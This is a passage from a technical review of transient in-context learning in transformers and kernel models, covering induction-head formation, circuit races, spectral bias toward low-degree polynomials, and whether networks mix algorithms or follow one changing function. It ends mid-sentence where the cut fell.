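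A task vector could represent either the pair frequencies or the probability of each stored chain. To find out which, Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read each from the task vectors, and compared the results with those from vectors optimized to represent one or the other. Decoding from the task vectors worked notably well only for chain identity, and only when the pool was small enough for the size of the network. The vectors from different chains also separated into clusters during training.

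### Swapping the task vector

If the second feedforward block takes the chain's identity from the task vector, replacing that vector should change which chain the network predicts. Gibson and colleagues ran a network trained on 128 chains on a sequence from chain A and saved the output of the second attention block. They then ran the network on a sequence from chain B, replacing that block's output with the saved one. The network now used chain A's transition matrix to predict from the current state of the chain B sequence. The reverse swap also worked, as did a similar experiment on the circuit for unigram retrieval.

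This result is stronger evidence than the match between predictions and formulas, because it shows that changing one internal vector changes the prediction as the proposed mechanism implies. However, Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit in a network trained on 32 chains, and the same edges were not enough to reproduce the predictions of networks trained on 64 or 128 chains. Reproducing those took many more connections. Task-vector swaps still worked in both cases, so the encode, average and decode structure seems to remain, with additional dependencies between blocks. The networks that generalize before memorizing are in this range, where the traced circuit is incomplete.

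The structure can also generalize. Gibson and colleagues built a small model with only the encoding, averaging and decoding steps. With enough training chains and a large enough task vector, it approximated bigram inference without an induction head. The circuits therefore work differently, but whether this one memorizes depends only on the pool of chains and the available capacity.

### Why the induction head appears suddenly

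In an induction head, the first attention block copies the previous state and the second compares those copies with the current state, so neither block helps with matching until the other works. Gibson and colleagues studied how training overcomes this mutual dependence in a reduced network with no feedforward blocks. They trained it on an unlimited supply of new chains and did so non-autoregressively, scoring only the prediction after the final state instead of a prediction at every position.

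The reduced network soon predicts from unigrams. Its progress then depends on two numbers that start at zero, the strength $\delta$ of the first block's attention to the previous state and the strength $\mu$ of the matching in the second block. Replacing the sums over a sequence with their averages gives a rough approximation in which the loss near this point changes only with the product $\delta\mu$. In this approximation, the loss is flat at the start, and making both numbers negative would lower the loss as much as making both positive.

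A more careful calculation finds two small effects that tilt the landscape the right way. The first is that chains sometimes return to a state they have just left. With 10 states, the average chance of being back in the same state two steps later is 10.8 percent, slightly above the 10 percent expected if the steps were independent. Using the previous state therefore slightly improves even a crude prediction, and $\delta$ grows. This advantage comes from a route through the network that contributes nothing to the finished induction head.

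The other effect concerns matching. Before the first block has learned to look one step back, it gives each position an average of the states so far. Take a position that holds a state often found after A. The state just before it is more likely than usual to be A, so A is slightly over-represented in the average there. Matching on A thus already points a little toward the states that follow A. At position $i$ the over-representation is of order $1/i$, and adding up these contributions over $L$ positions gives a sum of about $\log L$. Near the start,

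$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} \propto \frac{\log L}{L}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \propto \frac{1}{L}.$$

The matching strength grows faster and determines how long an induction head takes to form, so the formation time scales as $L/\log L$. Going from 256 to 1,024 states should make formation take about 3.2 times as long. When both numbers approach 1, the exponentials in the attention formula dominate and the loss drops sharply. The network makes steady progress before this drop, but the loss barely changes.

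To test the theory, Gibson and colleagues removed the tendency to return by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence. As predicted, $\mu$ still grew in proportion to time, but $\delta$ grew only as the square of time. The classification task provides a similar test. The unlabelled item is one of the items in the context, so if 55 of 100 labels are +1, its label has a 55 percent chance of being +1. This slight correlation pushes the gain in the useful direction. When Nguyen and Reddy forced every context to contain equal numbers of each label, many more networks failed to learn copying, and the threshold rose greatly.

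The $L/\log L$ law held in the reduced network and in a two-layer transformer without the first feedforward block. Training on every position changes the prediction to $L/(\log L)^2$, which also fitted with plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a common training method that rescales each weight's updates by their typical size, the formation time in that setting hardly depended on $L$. The law failed altogether with rotary encodings, which represent positions by rotating vectors. Gibson and colleagues use both AdamW and rotary encodings in their main network, so the theory does not predict when an induction head forms there, though it does explain why one can form abruptly.

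### How an early lead holds back the other circuit

The race also requires that one circuit's success affect the other. Gibson and colleagues represent the network's prediction as a mixture of two circuits, $a$ and $b$:

$$p = \vartheta\,p_a + (1-\vartheta)\,p_b,$$

where the gate $\vartheta$ lies between 0 and 1. Here $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities that each circuit gives to the state that actually comes next. Training on the loss $-\log p$ moves the gate in proportion to $p_a - p_b$, toward whichever circuit is currently doing better. The gate also scales the gradient, the signal that tells training how to change each weight. The weights of circuit $a$ receive a gradient multiplied by $\vartheta$, and those of circuit $b$ a gradient multiplied by $1-\vartheta$.

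Suppose circuit $a$ gives the correct state a probability of 0.12 and circuit $b$ gives it 0.10. The gate then shifts toward $a$. Once the gate's weight on $a$ reaches 0.9, an increase in $p_b$ counts only a ninth as much as an equal increase in $p_a$. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits develop, a small early lead can decide which circuit forms, even when the other would eventually have been better.

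*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses a gate, which chooses between a predictor that relies on stored information and one that relies on the context. The paper analyses which properties of the training data make in-context learning appear and later disappear.

### The threshold near 94 chains

In the Markov task, the first race is between unigram retrieval and bigram inference. Unigram retrieval takes longer to learn as the pool of chains grows, while the induction head for bigram inference forms at about the same step for any pool size. Below a certain number of chains, the network moves from unigram inference to unigram retrieval and never forms an induction head, whereas with more chains the induction head forms first.

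Gibson and colleagues put this threshold at about 94 chains. They counted an induction head as formed when, on average, more than 45 percent of the second block's attention went to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The lowest loss a network ever reached on new chains also dropped sharply at the threshold. As in the classification task, 64 networks trained on 94 chains with different random seeds split into two groups. Some formed the head early, and the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

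A threshold could also arise without a race. Gibson and colleagues calculate that the ideal version of unigram retrieval has a lower training loss than bigram inference for small pools and a higher one for large pools. The network might therefore just learn whichever of the two has the lower loss.

Two interventions test whether speed matters as well:

| Intervention | Intended effect | Change in the threshold |
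|---|---|---|
| Cut the gradient on the first block's attention to the previous state to one tenth | slower induction head | about twofold increase |
| Tell the second feedforward block which chain produced the sequence | faster memorizing | about tenfold increase |

Slowing the induction head is the cleaner of the two tests. It changes how fast some weights move but not what the network computes with any given weights, so both methods keep the same attainable loss and complexity. An account based only on loss and complexity therefore gives no reason for the threshold to move. The increase is modest for a tenfold cut, perhaps because the cut applies to only one of the head's two parts.

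Supplying the chain's identity has a larger effect, but besides speeding up memorizing, it lets a memorizing solution reach a lower loss, because the network no longer has to infer the chain from the context. Some of the tenfold increase may come from this lower loss. Gibson and colleagues did check that each intervention mainly affected its target. Supplying the identity sped up memorizing with small pools and left the induction head's formation unchanged with large ones. Cutting the gradient delayed the induction head without affecting memorizing.

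### Why the network later returns to memorizing

The gating argument explains which circuit forms first, but not why networks trained on intermediate pools switch from bigram inference to bigram retrieval long after the induction head has formed. By that argument alone, the first circuit should remain dominant, since the other receives little gradient.

Gibson and colleagues argue that the network returns to memorizing because memorizing can reach a lower loss. They calculate that with 128 chains, bigram retrieval comes close to its best possible loss after about 100 states, while bigram inference takes about 10,000 states to become comparable. Once the induction head works, most of the remaining avoidable loss on pool chains can be removed only by memorizing. The gradient toward memorizing is small but persistent, and over a long run it is enough to cause the return. Above a second threshold,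 near 7,000 chains, they expect the network's limited capacity to prevent the return.

The race therefore replaces only part of the first explanation. It explains the early lead by speed, without assuming a general preference for simple solutions, but still relies on the loss gap to explain why generalization fades. The two circuits in the later change are also less separate than those in the classification model. Both depend on the first attention block to fetch the previous state, so the switch to memorizing can keep that part and mainly requires changes to the second attention block and the feedforward blocks.

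The direct evidence for the race comes from classification and Markov chain tasks. The kernel models that Turnbull and Simon trained on regression show transient generalization even though they cannot form new circuits, so the effect can occur without a race.

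## Third explanation: the generalizing solution is the memorizing one half learned

Turnbull and Simon chose kernel models because an established theory predicts how such models learn. In their account, the model moves toward dMMSE throughout training. It learns the simplest parts first, and those parts alone come close to ridge. This would also explain why a model that underfits the pool does well on new tasks.

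### A learner with fixed features

Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the inputs in the training data. A kernel $K(z, z')$ is a formula for that similarity. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is $\exp(-\|z-z'\|^2/2s^2)$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward zero as they move apart. After training on inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the prediction is

$$\hat f(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,K(z, z_j),$$

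where training chooses the numbers $a_j$ to fit the known outputs, usually with a small penalty $\delta$ on complicated fits.

Each input $z$ here is a whole context, made up of the $L$ solved examples and the new $x$. It contains $(d+1)L + d$ numbers, which is 47 when $L = 7$ and $d = 5$. Kernel regression is the learner, while ridge and dMMSE are two functions of the context that it could learn.

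Every kernel corresponds to a fixed list of features, which are numbers computed from $z$, and kernel regression fits a weighted sum of them. Training changes the weights but never the features. A transformer can create new features, such as the copy of the previous state that an induction head relies on. Kernel regression cannot, so if it generalizes and then memorizes, the formation of circuits cannot be the cause. (Transformers may still contain separate circuits.)

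*MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) had already given evidence that attention is not essential for in-context regression. It reports that ordinary feedforward networks nearly match ridge regression with enough computation. However, those networks adapt their features, and they trained on unlimited tasks, so they had no fixed pool of tasks to memorize.

Turnbull and Simon also used random-feature networks, which approximate kernel regression. These networks have two layers, and training adjusts only the second, leaving the first at its random starting weights. The networks can be trained by gradient descent on billions of contexts, whereas exact kernel regression requires solving a system of $n$ equations for $n$ contexts.

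### Larger eigenvalues come first

In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) describe a kernel's inductive bias in terms of principal components. The first component is the direction in which the inputs' features vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. An input's position along a component, suitably scaled, is the value of one of the kernel's eigenfunctions at that input, and the variance along the component is the corresponding eigenvalue.

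A target function can be written as a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, and kernel regression learns the parts at different speeds. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, estimate that it recovers this fraction of the part with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, on average:

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \text{where } \kappa \text{ solves } \; \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa} + \frac{\delta}{\kappa} = n.$$

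The number $\kappa$ is the same for every part and falls as the number of training samples grows. Suppose two parts have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. When $\kappa$ is 0.1, the learner has recovered 91 percent of the first and 9 percent of the second. When $\kappa$ is 0.001, it has recovered nearly all of the first and 91 percent of the second. The fractions add up to at most $n$, so the learner can fully learn at most $n$ parts from $n$ samples, and parts with large eigenvalues make up most of this sum at first.

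This ordering is called spectral bias, and *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) also derives it.

For the kernels that Turnbull and Simon study, the functions with large eigenvalues are polynomials of low degree. These kernels are rotation-invariant, meaning that $K(z,z')$ depends only on the lengths of $z$ and $z'$ and the angle between them. When all contexts have roughly the same length, such a kernel is approximately

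$$K(z,z') \approx \sum_{\ell \ge 0} \frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}\,(z^\top z')^\ell.$$

The term with power $\ell$ gives the features of degree $\ell$, which are products of $\ell$ numbers from the context. If the coefficients $c_\ell$ shrink quickly, the eigenvalues get much smaller with each extra degree.

### The memorizing function, degree by degree

Kernel regression approaches dMMSE, the predictor with the lowest training loss, as the number of training contexts grows. Turnbull and Simon therefore split dMMSE into polynomials.

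Only polynomials of odd degree contribute. If every number in a context changes sign, the same task fits the examples equally well, and the correct prediction for the new input changes sign too. Polynomials of even degree would leave the prediction unchanged.

Each term contains the new input $x_{L+1}$ once. The rest comes from the examples, mainly through the sum $S = \sum_i y_i x_i$:

| Degree | Main ingredient besides the new input | Statistic of the pool that first appears in full |
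|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | mean |
| 3 | $S$ | covariance |
| 5 | products of two entries of $S$ | skewness |
| 7 | products of three entries of $S$ | kurtosis |

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis how heavy its tails are. Statisticians call all four of these statistics cumulants, and the series continues without end. Each cumulant holds the information that the lower ones leave out. (Parts of a higher cumulant can enter at a lower degree than the table shows.)

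All cumulants of a Gaussian beyond the mean and covariance are zero. A finite pool of tasks drawn from a Gaussian still has some skewness and excess kurtosis by chance. A learner needs these higher statistics to single out the pool tasks, but using them makes it worse on new tasks.

Part of this argument is exact. Turnbull and Simon prove that replacing the pool in the dMMSE formula with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance gives ridge regression with that mean and covariance as its prior. For a pool much larger than $d$, this is close to ordinary ridge. The step from statistics to degrees, which claims that dMMSE cut off at degree three is close to ridge, is approximate.

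Cutting off at degree three here means taking the best approximation to dMMSE that uses terms up to that degree. Dropping the later terms of a power series gives a different answer, because the dropped terms overlap with the ones that remain. In one ridge case that Turnbull and Simon work out, with $d$ = 2 and $L$ = 6, dropping terms makes the degree-three coefficient 43 percent too large.

### The pool of two tasks again

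The pool with only the tasks +1 and −1 is small enough to work through by hand. Take one example at $x = 1$, with σ² = 0.25. The dMMSE estimate simplifies to

$$\hat w = \tanh(4y),$$

an S-shaped curve that levels off at the two stored tasks.

The straight line through the origin that best approximates this curve on training data has slope $1/1.25 = 0.8$. Ridge gives the same line, $y/(1+0.25)$. The slope depends only on the pool's mean and variance, which are 0 and 1, as for the Gaussian.

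Now add a cubic term. The best fit becomes roughly $1.23\,y - 0.20\,y^3$, and the pool's kurtosis now affects the coefficients. The mean squared errors of the estimated task are:

| Approximation to dMMSE | Error on the two pool tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (ridge) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Line plus cubic term | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Full dMMSE | 0.07 | 0.43 |

Each refinement lowers the error on the pool, but the first one beyond the line greatly increases the error on new tasks. That error is even higher than full dMMSE's because a cubic keeps growing at large $y$, where the true curve levels off. In the general scheme, the cubic term in $y$ has degree seven. The degree-five term is missing because the pool is symmetric and so has no skewness.

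### The degree-three term and what it leaves out

With inputs of variance 1, Turnbull and Simon's approximation after degree three corresponds to the task estimate

$$\hat w_3 = \hat\mu + \frac{1}{L+d+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i - L\hat\mu\Big),$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the mean of the pool. (They use inputs of variance $1/d$, which changes the constants.) Since $y_i$ is roughly $w^\top x_i$, each product $y_i x_i$ is a crude estimate of $w$, and the sum of all $L$ averages out to $Lw$.

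The divisor is larger than $L$ because a few random inputs never cover all directions evenly, which makes the sum unreliable even without noise in the outputs. For a pool with mean zero and the same covariance as the Gaussian, multiplying the sum by $1/(L+d+1+\sigma^2)$ gives the smallest expected error. The earlier formula omits $\sigma^2$ because it is small in the standard task.

On average, then, the estimate is the true task shrunk by the factor

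$$\frac{L}{L+d+1}.$$

Turnbull and Simon treat this as the fraction of the generalizing solution that degree three captures. This fraction is 0.64 for $L$ = 16 and $d$ = 8, and reaching 0.95 would take 171 examples.

Ridge corrects for the uneven inputs with its inverse matrix, $(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$. As a polynomial, this correction needs terms of degree five and above. The most important one adds a further

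$$\frac{(d+1)L}{(L+d+1)(L+d+3)},$$

or 0.21 at the same sizes, for a total of 0.85. The correction is part of dMMSE too, so the learner does reach it eventually. But its eigenvalue is lower, and the terms that carry the pool's skewness have the same degree. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks able to adapt their features often learn the correction earlier when the pool has little skewness.

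The theory can describe transformers only if something like this conjecture holds. With $L$ = 16, $d$ = 8 and σ² = 0.25, the best degree-three prediction has an expected squared error of about 2.9 on new tasks, excluding output noise, compared with about 0.3 for ridge. At their best, Panwar and colleagues' transformers matched ridge's loss, so they must have computed much more of ridge than its degree-three part.

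With $n$ contexts, the learner can fit roughly the $n$ eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. About $L^2d^2/2$ eigenfunctions of degree two have larger eigenvalues than the degree-three term, so the learner has to fit them first, even though they contribute nothing to the prediction because their degree is even. For $L = 7$ and $d = 5$, the estimated number of contexts needed to learn the degree-three term is therefore about 610.

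### Three phases of learning

The theory predicts that the learner first applies the mean of the pool to every context, then adds the degree-three term and generalizes, and finally memorizes as it adds the higher-degree terms. Turnbull and Simon tested this with kernel regression on a pool of 16 tasks, again with $L$ = 7 and $d$ = 5.

As the number of training contexts grew, the error on pool tasks fell steadily, and the error on new tasks fell close to ridge's level. Theory and measurement agreed very well for up to 50,000 contexts, the most the experiments could use. The return to dMMSE lies beyond that range, so for kernel regression the third phase is a prediction, calculated for up to $10^{12}$ contexts.

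Two choices made this test easier. The kernel was designed without the useless even-degree terms, on the assumption that ordinary rotation-invariant kernels would behave the same way with more data. The inputs in every context were also adjusted to cover all directions evenly. This makes ridge itself a polynomial of degree three, so the learner could approximate ridge more closely than it would with ordinary random inputs.

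A second test used a standard Gaussian kernel and unadjusted inputs, with pools of 1, 4, 16 and 256 tasks and up to about 25,600 contexts. The predicted errors again matched the measured ones. The predictions come from the kernel and the pool, with no constants fitted to the learning curves, so the match is stronger support than a good fit from an adjustable formula.

The third phase did appear in random-feature networks. Turnbull and Simon trained these on 8 tasks with $d$ = 4 and $L$ = 5, for 3.3 million steps of 1,024 contexts, or about 3.4 billion contexts in total. Alongside the error, they measured how much of each polynomial the network's function contained:

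| Contexts seen | What the network adds | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than about $10^5$ | the mean of the pool | above dMMSE's |
| about $10^5$ to $10^6$ | the degree-three term | drops below dMMSE's |
| more than about $10^7$ | terms of degree five | rises back toward dMMSE's |

The error was lowest once the network had fully learned the degree-three term, and it rose as the degree-five terms appeared. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation because it links the loss of generalization to specific terms in a model with fixed features. The pool had first been adjusted so that its covariance exactly matched the Gaussian's, which removes one source of error on new tasks. Even so, the factor $L/(L+d+1)$ is only 0.5 at these sizes, so with the degree-three term alone the network performs much worse than ridge regression.

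The estimate $L^2d^2/2$ gives only 200 contexts for this network, far fewer than it needed. The estimate applies to a learner that fits all its stored data exactly, whereas gradient descent used each context for a single small step. But exact fitting also needed more contexts than estimated. For a random-feature model with $d$ = 4 and $L$ = 4, solved exactly, the estimate is 128 contexts, but the error on new tasks fell below dMMSE's only after about 4,000 and stayed well above ridge's throughout. The formula seems more useful for describing how the required number of contexts grows with $L$ and $d$ than for predicting when a particular model will generalize.

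### Why linear attention cannot show transience

Most mathematical theories of in-context regression study linear attention, a simplified layer without the exponentials and normalization of ordinary attention. Lu and colleagues reduce the prediction of one such layer to

$$\hat y = x_{L+1}^\top\Big(A\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i + b\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i^2\Big),$$

where training sets the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. Every term is a product of three numbers from the context, so the layer computes a polynomial of degree three whatever its weights are. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, explains why this can be enough to generalize: if the layer learns the inverse of the inputs' covariance, the first sum recovers the task.

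The linear attention layer cannot represent dMMSE, which needs exponentials. It never learns the higher-degree terms that pull predictions toward stored tasks, however long it trains. Turnbull and Simon conclude that theories based on linear attention cannot capture transience.

Lu and colleagues report a change from memorization to generalization as the pool grows, but they use "memorization" for any gap between the errors on new tasks and pool tasks. With long contexts and plenty of training data, this gap closes at $M = d$. A pool with fewer tasks than dimensions leaves some directions of task space empty, so the layer has no data for learning them. The gap therefore depends on the pool's covariance and can arise without the layer storing individual tasks. At $d = 8$ the change would come at 8 tasks, whereas the transformers of Raventós and colleagues still behaved like dMMSE with a pool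 of 64 tasks.

Linear attention's error can also rise and fall as the training set grows. It peaks when the number of training contexts is about $d^2$, which is roughly the number of weights. The peak appears on both pool tasks and new tasks, so it isn't caused by a switch from one predictor to the other.

*What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds a related limit when the tasks are nonlinear. The layer extracts only the linear part of the task, and the rest acts as extra noise.

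### A parallel in image generation

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, present a similar puzzle. The function that exactly minimizes their training loss can only reproduce training images, yet in practice the models produce new ones. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained them on small greyscale photographs of faces. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. The models began copying training images later, after roughly 300 steps per image in the training set, or around 300,000 steps for a set of 1,024.

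The paper explains the delay with a random-feature model, in which the time needed to learn each part of the target is the inverse of its eigenvalue. The model first learns the smooth part, which is close to what unlimited images would give, and then the irregular part, which depends on the particular images in the training set. The details differ from in-context regression, but here too a model with fixed features reaches a general solution before a memorizing one.

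### How far the theory reaches

The calculation relies on several approximations. Turnbull and Simon's method for finding the eigenfunctions assumes that the coefficients $c_\ell$ shrink quickly, and they have no general proof that it works. They found that its results agreed well with numerical ones for four kernels, each with a different pool size. The equations that predict error from the eigenvalues also treat the eigenfunctions as if they were independent Gaussian variables. This approximation fails when $d = 1$, where the measured error can exceed the prediction, but they saw no failure in higher dimensions.

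The results cover linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Turnbull and Simon expect low-degree parts of the memorizing function to explain generalization in other in-context tasks, but they have not shown this and do not analyse Markov chains.

Memorizing without adaptable features also takes a very large amount of training data. In random-feature networks with $d$ = 8 and $L$ = 15, close to the sizes in the transformer experiments, Turnbull and Simon stopped training at the degree-three stage, after at most about 4 billion contexts. They estimate that the degree-five terms would begin to appear only after at least a hundred times more contexts. The transformers of Carroll and colleagues reached dMMSE on pools of up to 128 tasks within about 154 million sequences. Adapting features must therefore make the higher-degree terms far easier to learn, and the kernel theory does not describe how.

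The order of learning may still carry over. Karkada and colleagues' kernel theory correctly predicted the order in which feedforward networks that adapt their features learned polynomials of image data. Turnbull and Simon delayed memorization in transformers by weakening the pool's higher statistics while keeping the number of tasks fixed.

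## Separate algorithms or one changing function

The circuit-race account and the kernel theory differ on what a network contains while it changes. In a race, two mechanisms exist side by side and the balance between them shifts. The kernel theory instead describes a single function that keeps gaining terms and passes near ridge on its way to dMMSE. The trade-off between loss and complexity is compatible with either account. For instance, the weighted average that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted describes only a network's outputs.

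### Fitting a mixture of four algorithms

Park and colleagues tested for coexisting algorithms with a method they call linear interpolation of algorithms. They take a network partway through training, run it on sequences from pool chains, and find the blend of their four algorithms that best reproduces its predictions. If $p_{\text{net}}$ is the network's distribution over the next state and $p_a$ is the distribution from algorithm $a$, they choose the weights $w_a$ that minimize

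$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p_{\text{net}} - \sum_a w_a\,p_a\big)^2\Big], \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a = 1.$$

The weights are the same for every sequence. None of them can be negative, so two algorithms can't cancel each other's errors. Park and colleagues repeat the fit for every pool size at many points in training.

The fits are nearly perfect, with a remaining error of about 0.001 in most places and about 0.005 at its largest. With 64 chains, unigram inference has most of the weight at first, and then bigram inference takes over. After about 1,000 steps, the weight starts to move slowly to bigram retrieval. Such changes may not be visible in the training loss. In a network trained on 128 chains with learned position codes, the error on pool chains fell smoothly while the dominant algorithm changed.

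A flexible enough method can fit anything, so Park and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they replaced the four algorithms with arbitrary ones, such as always predicting state 0. The fitted weights then stayed roughly constant through training and showed no phases. In the second, they included both the arbitrary algorithms and the original four, and the arbitrary ones got almost no weight.

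They also used the weights from pool chains to predict the network's error on new chains, which is a harder test because bigram inference and bigram retrieval differ much more there. With 64 chains, the predicted error fell and then rose, much as the measured error did. The shift between algorithms on the training task therefore accounts for most of the loss of generalization.

### What a good fit leaves open

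A fit to the outputs doesn't show that the network computes the two answers separately and then averages them. In the regression pool with only the tasks +1 and −1, ridge estimates 0.40 and dMMSE estimates 0.96 from one example with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$. A network's estimate of 0.68 would match an equal mix of the two, whether or not it computed them separately.

It could also come from a single function. Take a prior made of two Gaussian clouds centred at $+m$ and $-m$, each with variance $s^2$, and set $m^2 + s^2 = 1$ so that the overall variance stays at 1. After one example at $x = 1$, the posterior mean is

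$$\hat w = \frac{s^2 y + \sigma^2 m \tanh\!\big(\tfrac{m y}{s^2+\sigma^2}\big)}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

At $s = 1$ the clouds merge into the standard Gaussian and the formula becomes ridge. At $s = 0$ they shrink to the two stored tasks and it becomes dMMSE. A network could go all the way from one to the other by gradually sharpening its prior, without ever containing both. With $s^2 = 0.135$ the estimate at $y = 0.5$ is also 0.68:

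| Observed $y$ | Half ridge, half dMMSE | Single function with $s^2 = 0.135$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.31 |

On contexts from the pool, the mean squared difference between the two columns is about 0.0014. The single function differs from ridge alone, or from dMMSE alone, by about 0.034. Fitting a mixture of ridge and dMMSE to the single function would give weights very close to one half and a small remaining error.

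More contexts and finer measurements can tell these two candidates apart, but they can't always show whether a model uses separate algorithms or one changing function. Suppose a prior gives half its probability to the pool and half to the whole Gaussian. Its posterior mean is a single Bayesian estimate, but it is also exactly a weighted average of dMMSE and ridge, with weights that depend on how well each half of the prior explains the context. Both descriptions are correct, so measuring the outputs can't favour either one.

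Park and colleagues' results are weak evidence for such context-dependent weights, because the network's error on new chains is always slightly lower than the fitted mixture predicts. Park and colleagues suggest that bigram retrieval forms on top of bigram inference, with a circuit that triggers retrieval mainly for sequences from the pool. A single predictor with a combined prior would also have lower error than the fitted mixture predicts.

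Deep inside a phase, one algorithm has nearly all the weight, so a close fit shows only that the network matches that algorithm. Fits at the boundaries between phases test the mixture itself, and these are the worst, although still close. Park and colleagues attribute the deviations to small nonlinear effects, but they did not compare the mixture with a single intermediate function.

The relative distance that Wurgaft and colleagues use has a similar limitation. A network that scores 0.5 is equally far from both predictors, but it could be halfway between them or far from the line that joins them. The second case is unlikely in the tasks they studied, because they also fit the networks' predictions closely.

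### Inside the Markov networks

Park and colleagues looked for stored chains in the last feedforward block of their networks. Each of its 256 neurons adds a fixed vector to the running total, scaled by how active the neuron is. They converted each vector into a distribution over next states, as if it alone determined the prediction. They then took rows from the transition matrices and found the neuron that best matched each row. If the block stores the pool, rows from pool chains should have closer matches than rows from new chains. The average KL divergences in the finished networks were:

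| Chains in the pool | Rows from pool chains | Rows from new chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

An untrained network scored 0.34. Park and colleagues conclude that they can recover transition matrices from the neurons when bigram retrieval dominates, but not when bigram inference does. The evidence is clear with 4 chains, where the gap between pool rows and new rows opened as the network entered bigram retrieval, but this network never generalizes. With 64 chains, where generalization is transient, the gap is only 0.02 and opened only partly during training.

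The method may be too crude for larger pools. A pool of 64 chains has 640 rows, too many for 256 neurons to store at one row per neuron. Park and colleagues had to combine more neurons to reconstruct a row as the pool grew, which suggests that the network spreads each chain over many neurons. Even when the method finds stored chains, it shows only that a memorizing mechanism exists, not whether a generalizing one is still working alongside it.

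Attention patterns are more informative on this point. In a network with one attention head per layer, trained on 64 chains, Park and colleagues found:

| Step | Dominant algorithm | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | unigram inference | most of the context | most of the context |
| 855 | bigram inference | the previous state | states that followed the current one earlier |
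| about 110,000 | bigram retrieval | the previous state and partly the current one | most of the context |

By the end of training, the matching in the second layer is gone. Gibson and colleagues measured the same difference between the two bigram phases in their own networks. A network that ends up memorizing therefore doesn't seem to keep a working induction head.

The circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced are also distinct, and swapping internal vectors between sequences confirmed that the memorizing circuit works as they describe. This evidence is strong for networks that clearly match one algorithm, but weaker for networks that are shifting from one algorithm to another.

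Park and colleagues blended the attention maps from before and after a transition from matching to averaging, and the blend correlated highly with the actual map during the transition. They take this as support for two algorithms operating together. But a head has only one attention pattern for a given sequence, so an intermediate pattern could equally come from a single mechanism partway through that change. Park and colleagues note that they ran no causal tests of these patterns.

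The map of phases hardly changed when Park and colleagues varied the number of attention heads from 1 to 16. They had expected more heads to let a network hold more algorithms at once, and a single head to make the transitions sharper. Either several algorithms can share a head, as they suggest, or the network doesn't need to keep them separate.

Gibson and colleagues also forced the second attention layer of a transformer to spread its attention evenly, which prevents an induction head from forming. The usual four phases still appeared when the network's vectors had about 100 entries, enough to hold a full 10-by-10 transition matrix. The structure that encodes pairs, averages them and decodes the result can thus both generalize and memorize in a transformer without a second circuit. This shows only what is possible, since their main network has just 64 entries per vector and does form an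 induction head.

### Rival strategies with shared parts

Two strategies can also produce different behaviour while sharing much of the same machinery. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found this in a transformer trained to label handwritten characters. The model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no feedforward blocks. It receives two labelled images, then a third image that shows the same character as one of the first two. The training set has 12,800 characters with fixed labels.

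As in the earlier experiments, the network shifts from copying labels to recalling stored ones, but even at the end of training it answers correctly only if the right label appears somewhere in the context. The label can be next to the wrong image. This strategy is called context-constrained in-weights learning. It resembles dMMSE in one respect, since the context selects among stored possibilities.

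One test swaps the two labels in the context to see which strategy dominates. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y always had 25. The test pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then asks for the label of X. Copying from the context gives 25, while recalling the label from training gives 24. Separate tests, each of which only one strategy can pass, showed that both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Over this period, the answers on the swapped test shifted from the copied label to the remembered one.

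Singh and colleagues then swapped layers between checkpoints of the same training run. They put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. For checkpoints after the initial plateau, this hardly changed the network's behaviour, so a second layer from a memorizing network worked about as well for copying. When they instead fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and used later versions of the second layer, the behaviour stayed as it was at that checkpoint.

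The switch therefore happens entirely in the first layer. Its heads at first attend to the previous position, so each label carries information about the image before it. Later they attend to their own position, so each label carries information only about itself. Throughout training, the second layer finds the label that best matches the last image and copies it to the output. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer eventually converts each label into a typical representation of its character, but they couldn't verify this directly.

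The shared layer also lets one strategy help the other form. On data that only copying can solve, a new network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when given the finished second layer from a normal run, with that layer kept fixed. That layer might have carried traces of the earlier copying phase, so a further experiment used second layers from a network trained on data that only the memorizing strategy can solve. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training still helped, while earlier and later ones did not.

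They summarize the interaction in a small model that learns four vectors. Copying needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and memorizing needs $d$, $b$ and $c$, so they share two parts. If $E_{\text{copy}}$ and $E_{\text{mem}}$ are the squared errors of the two products, the loss is

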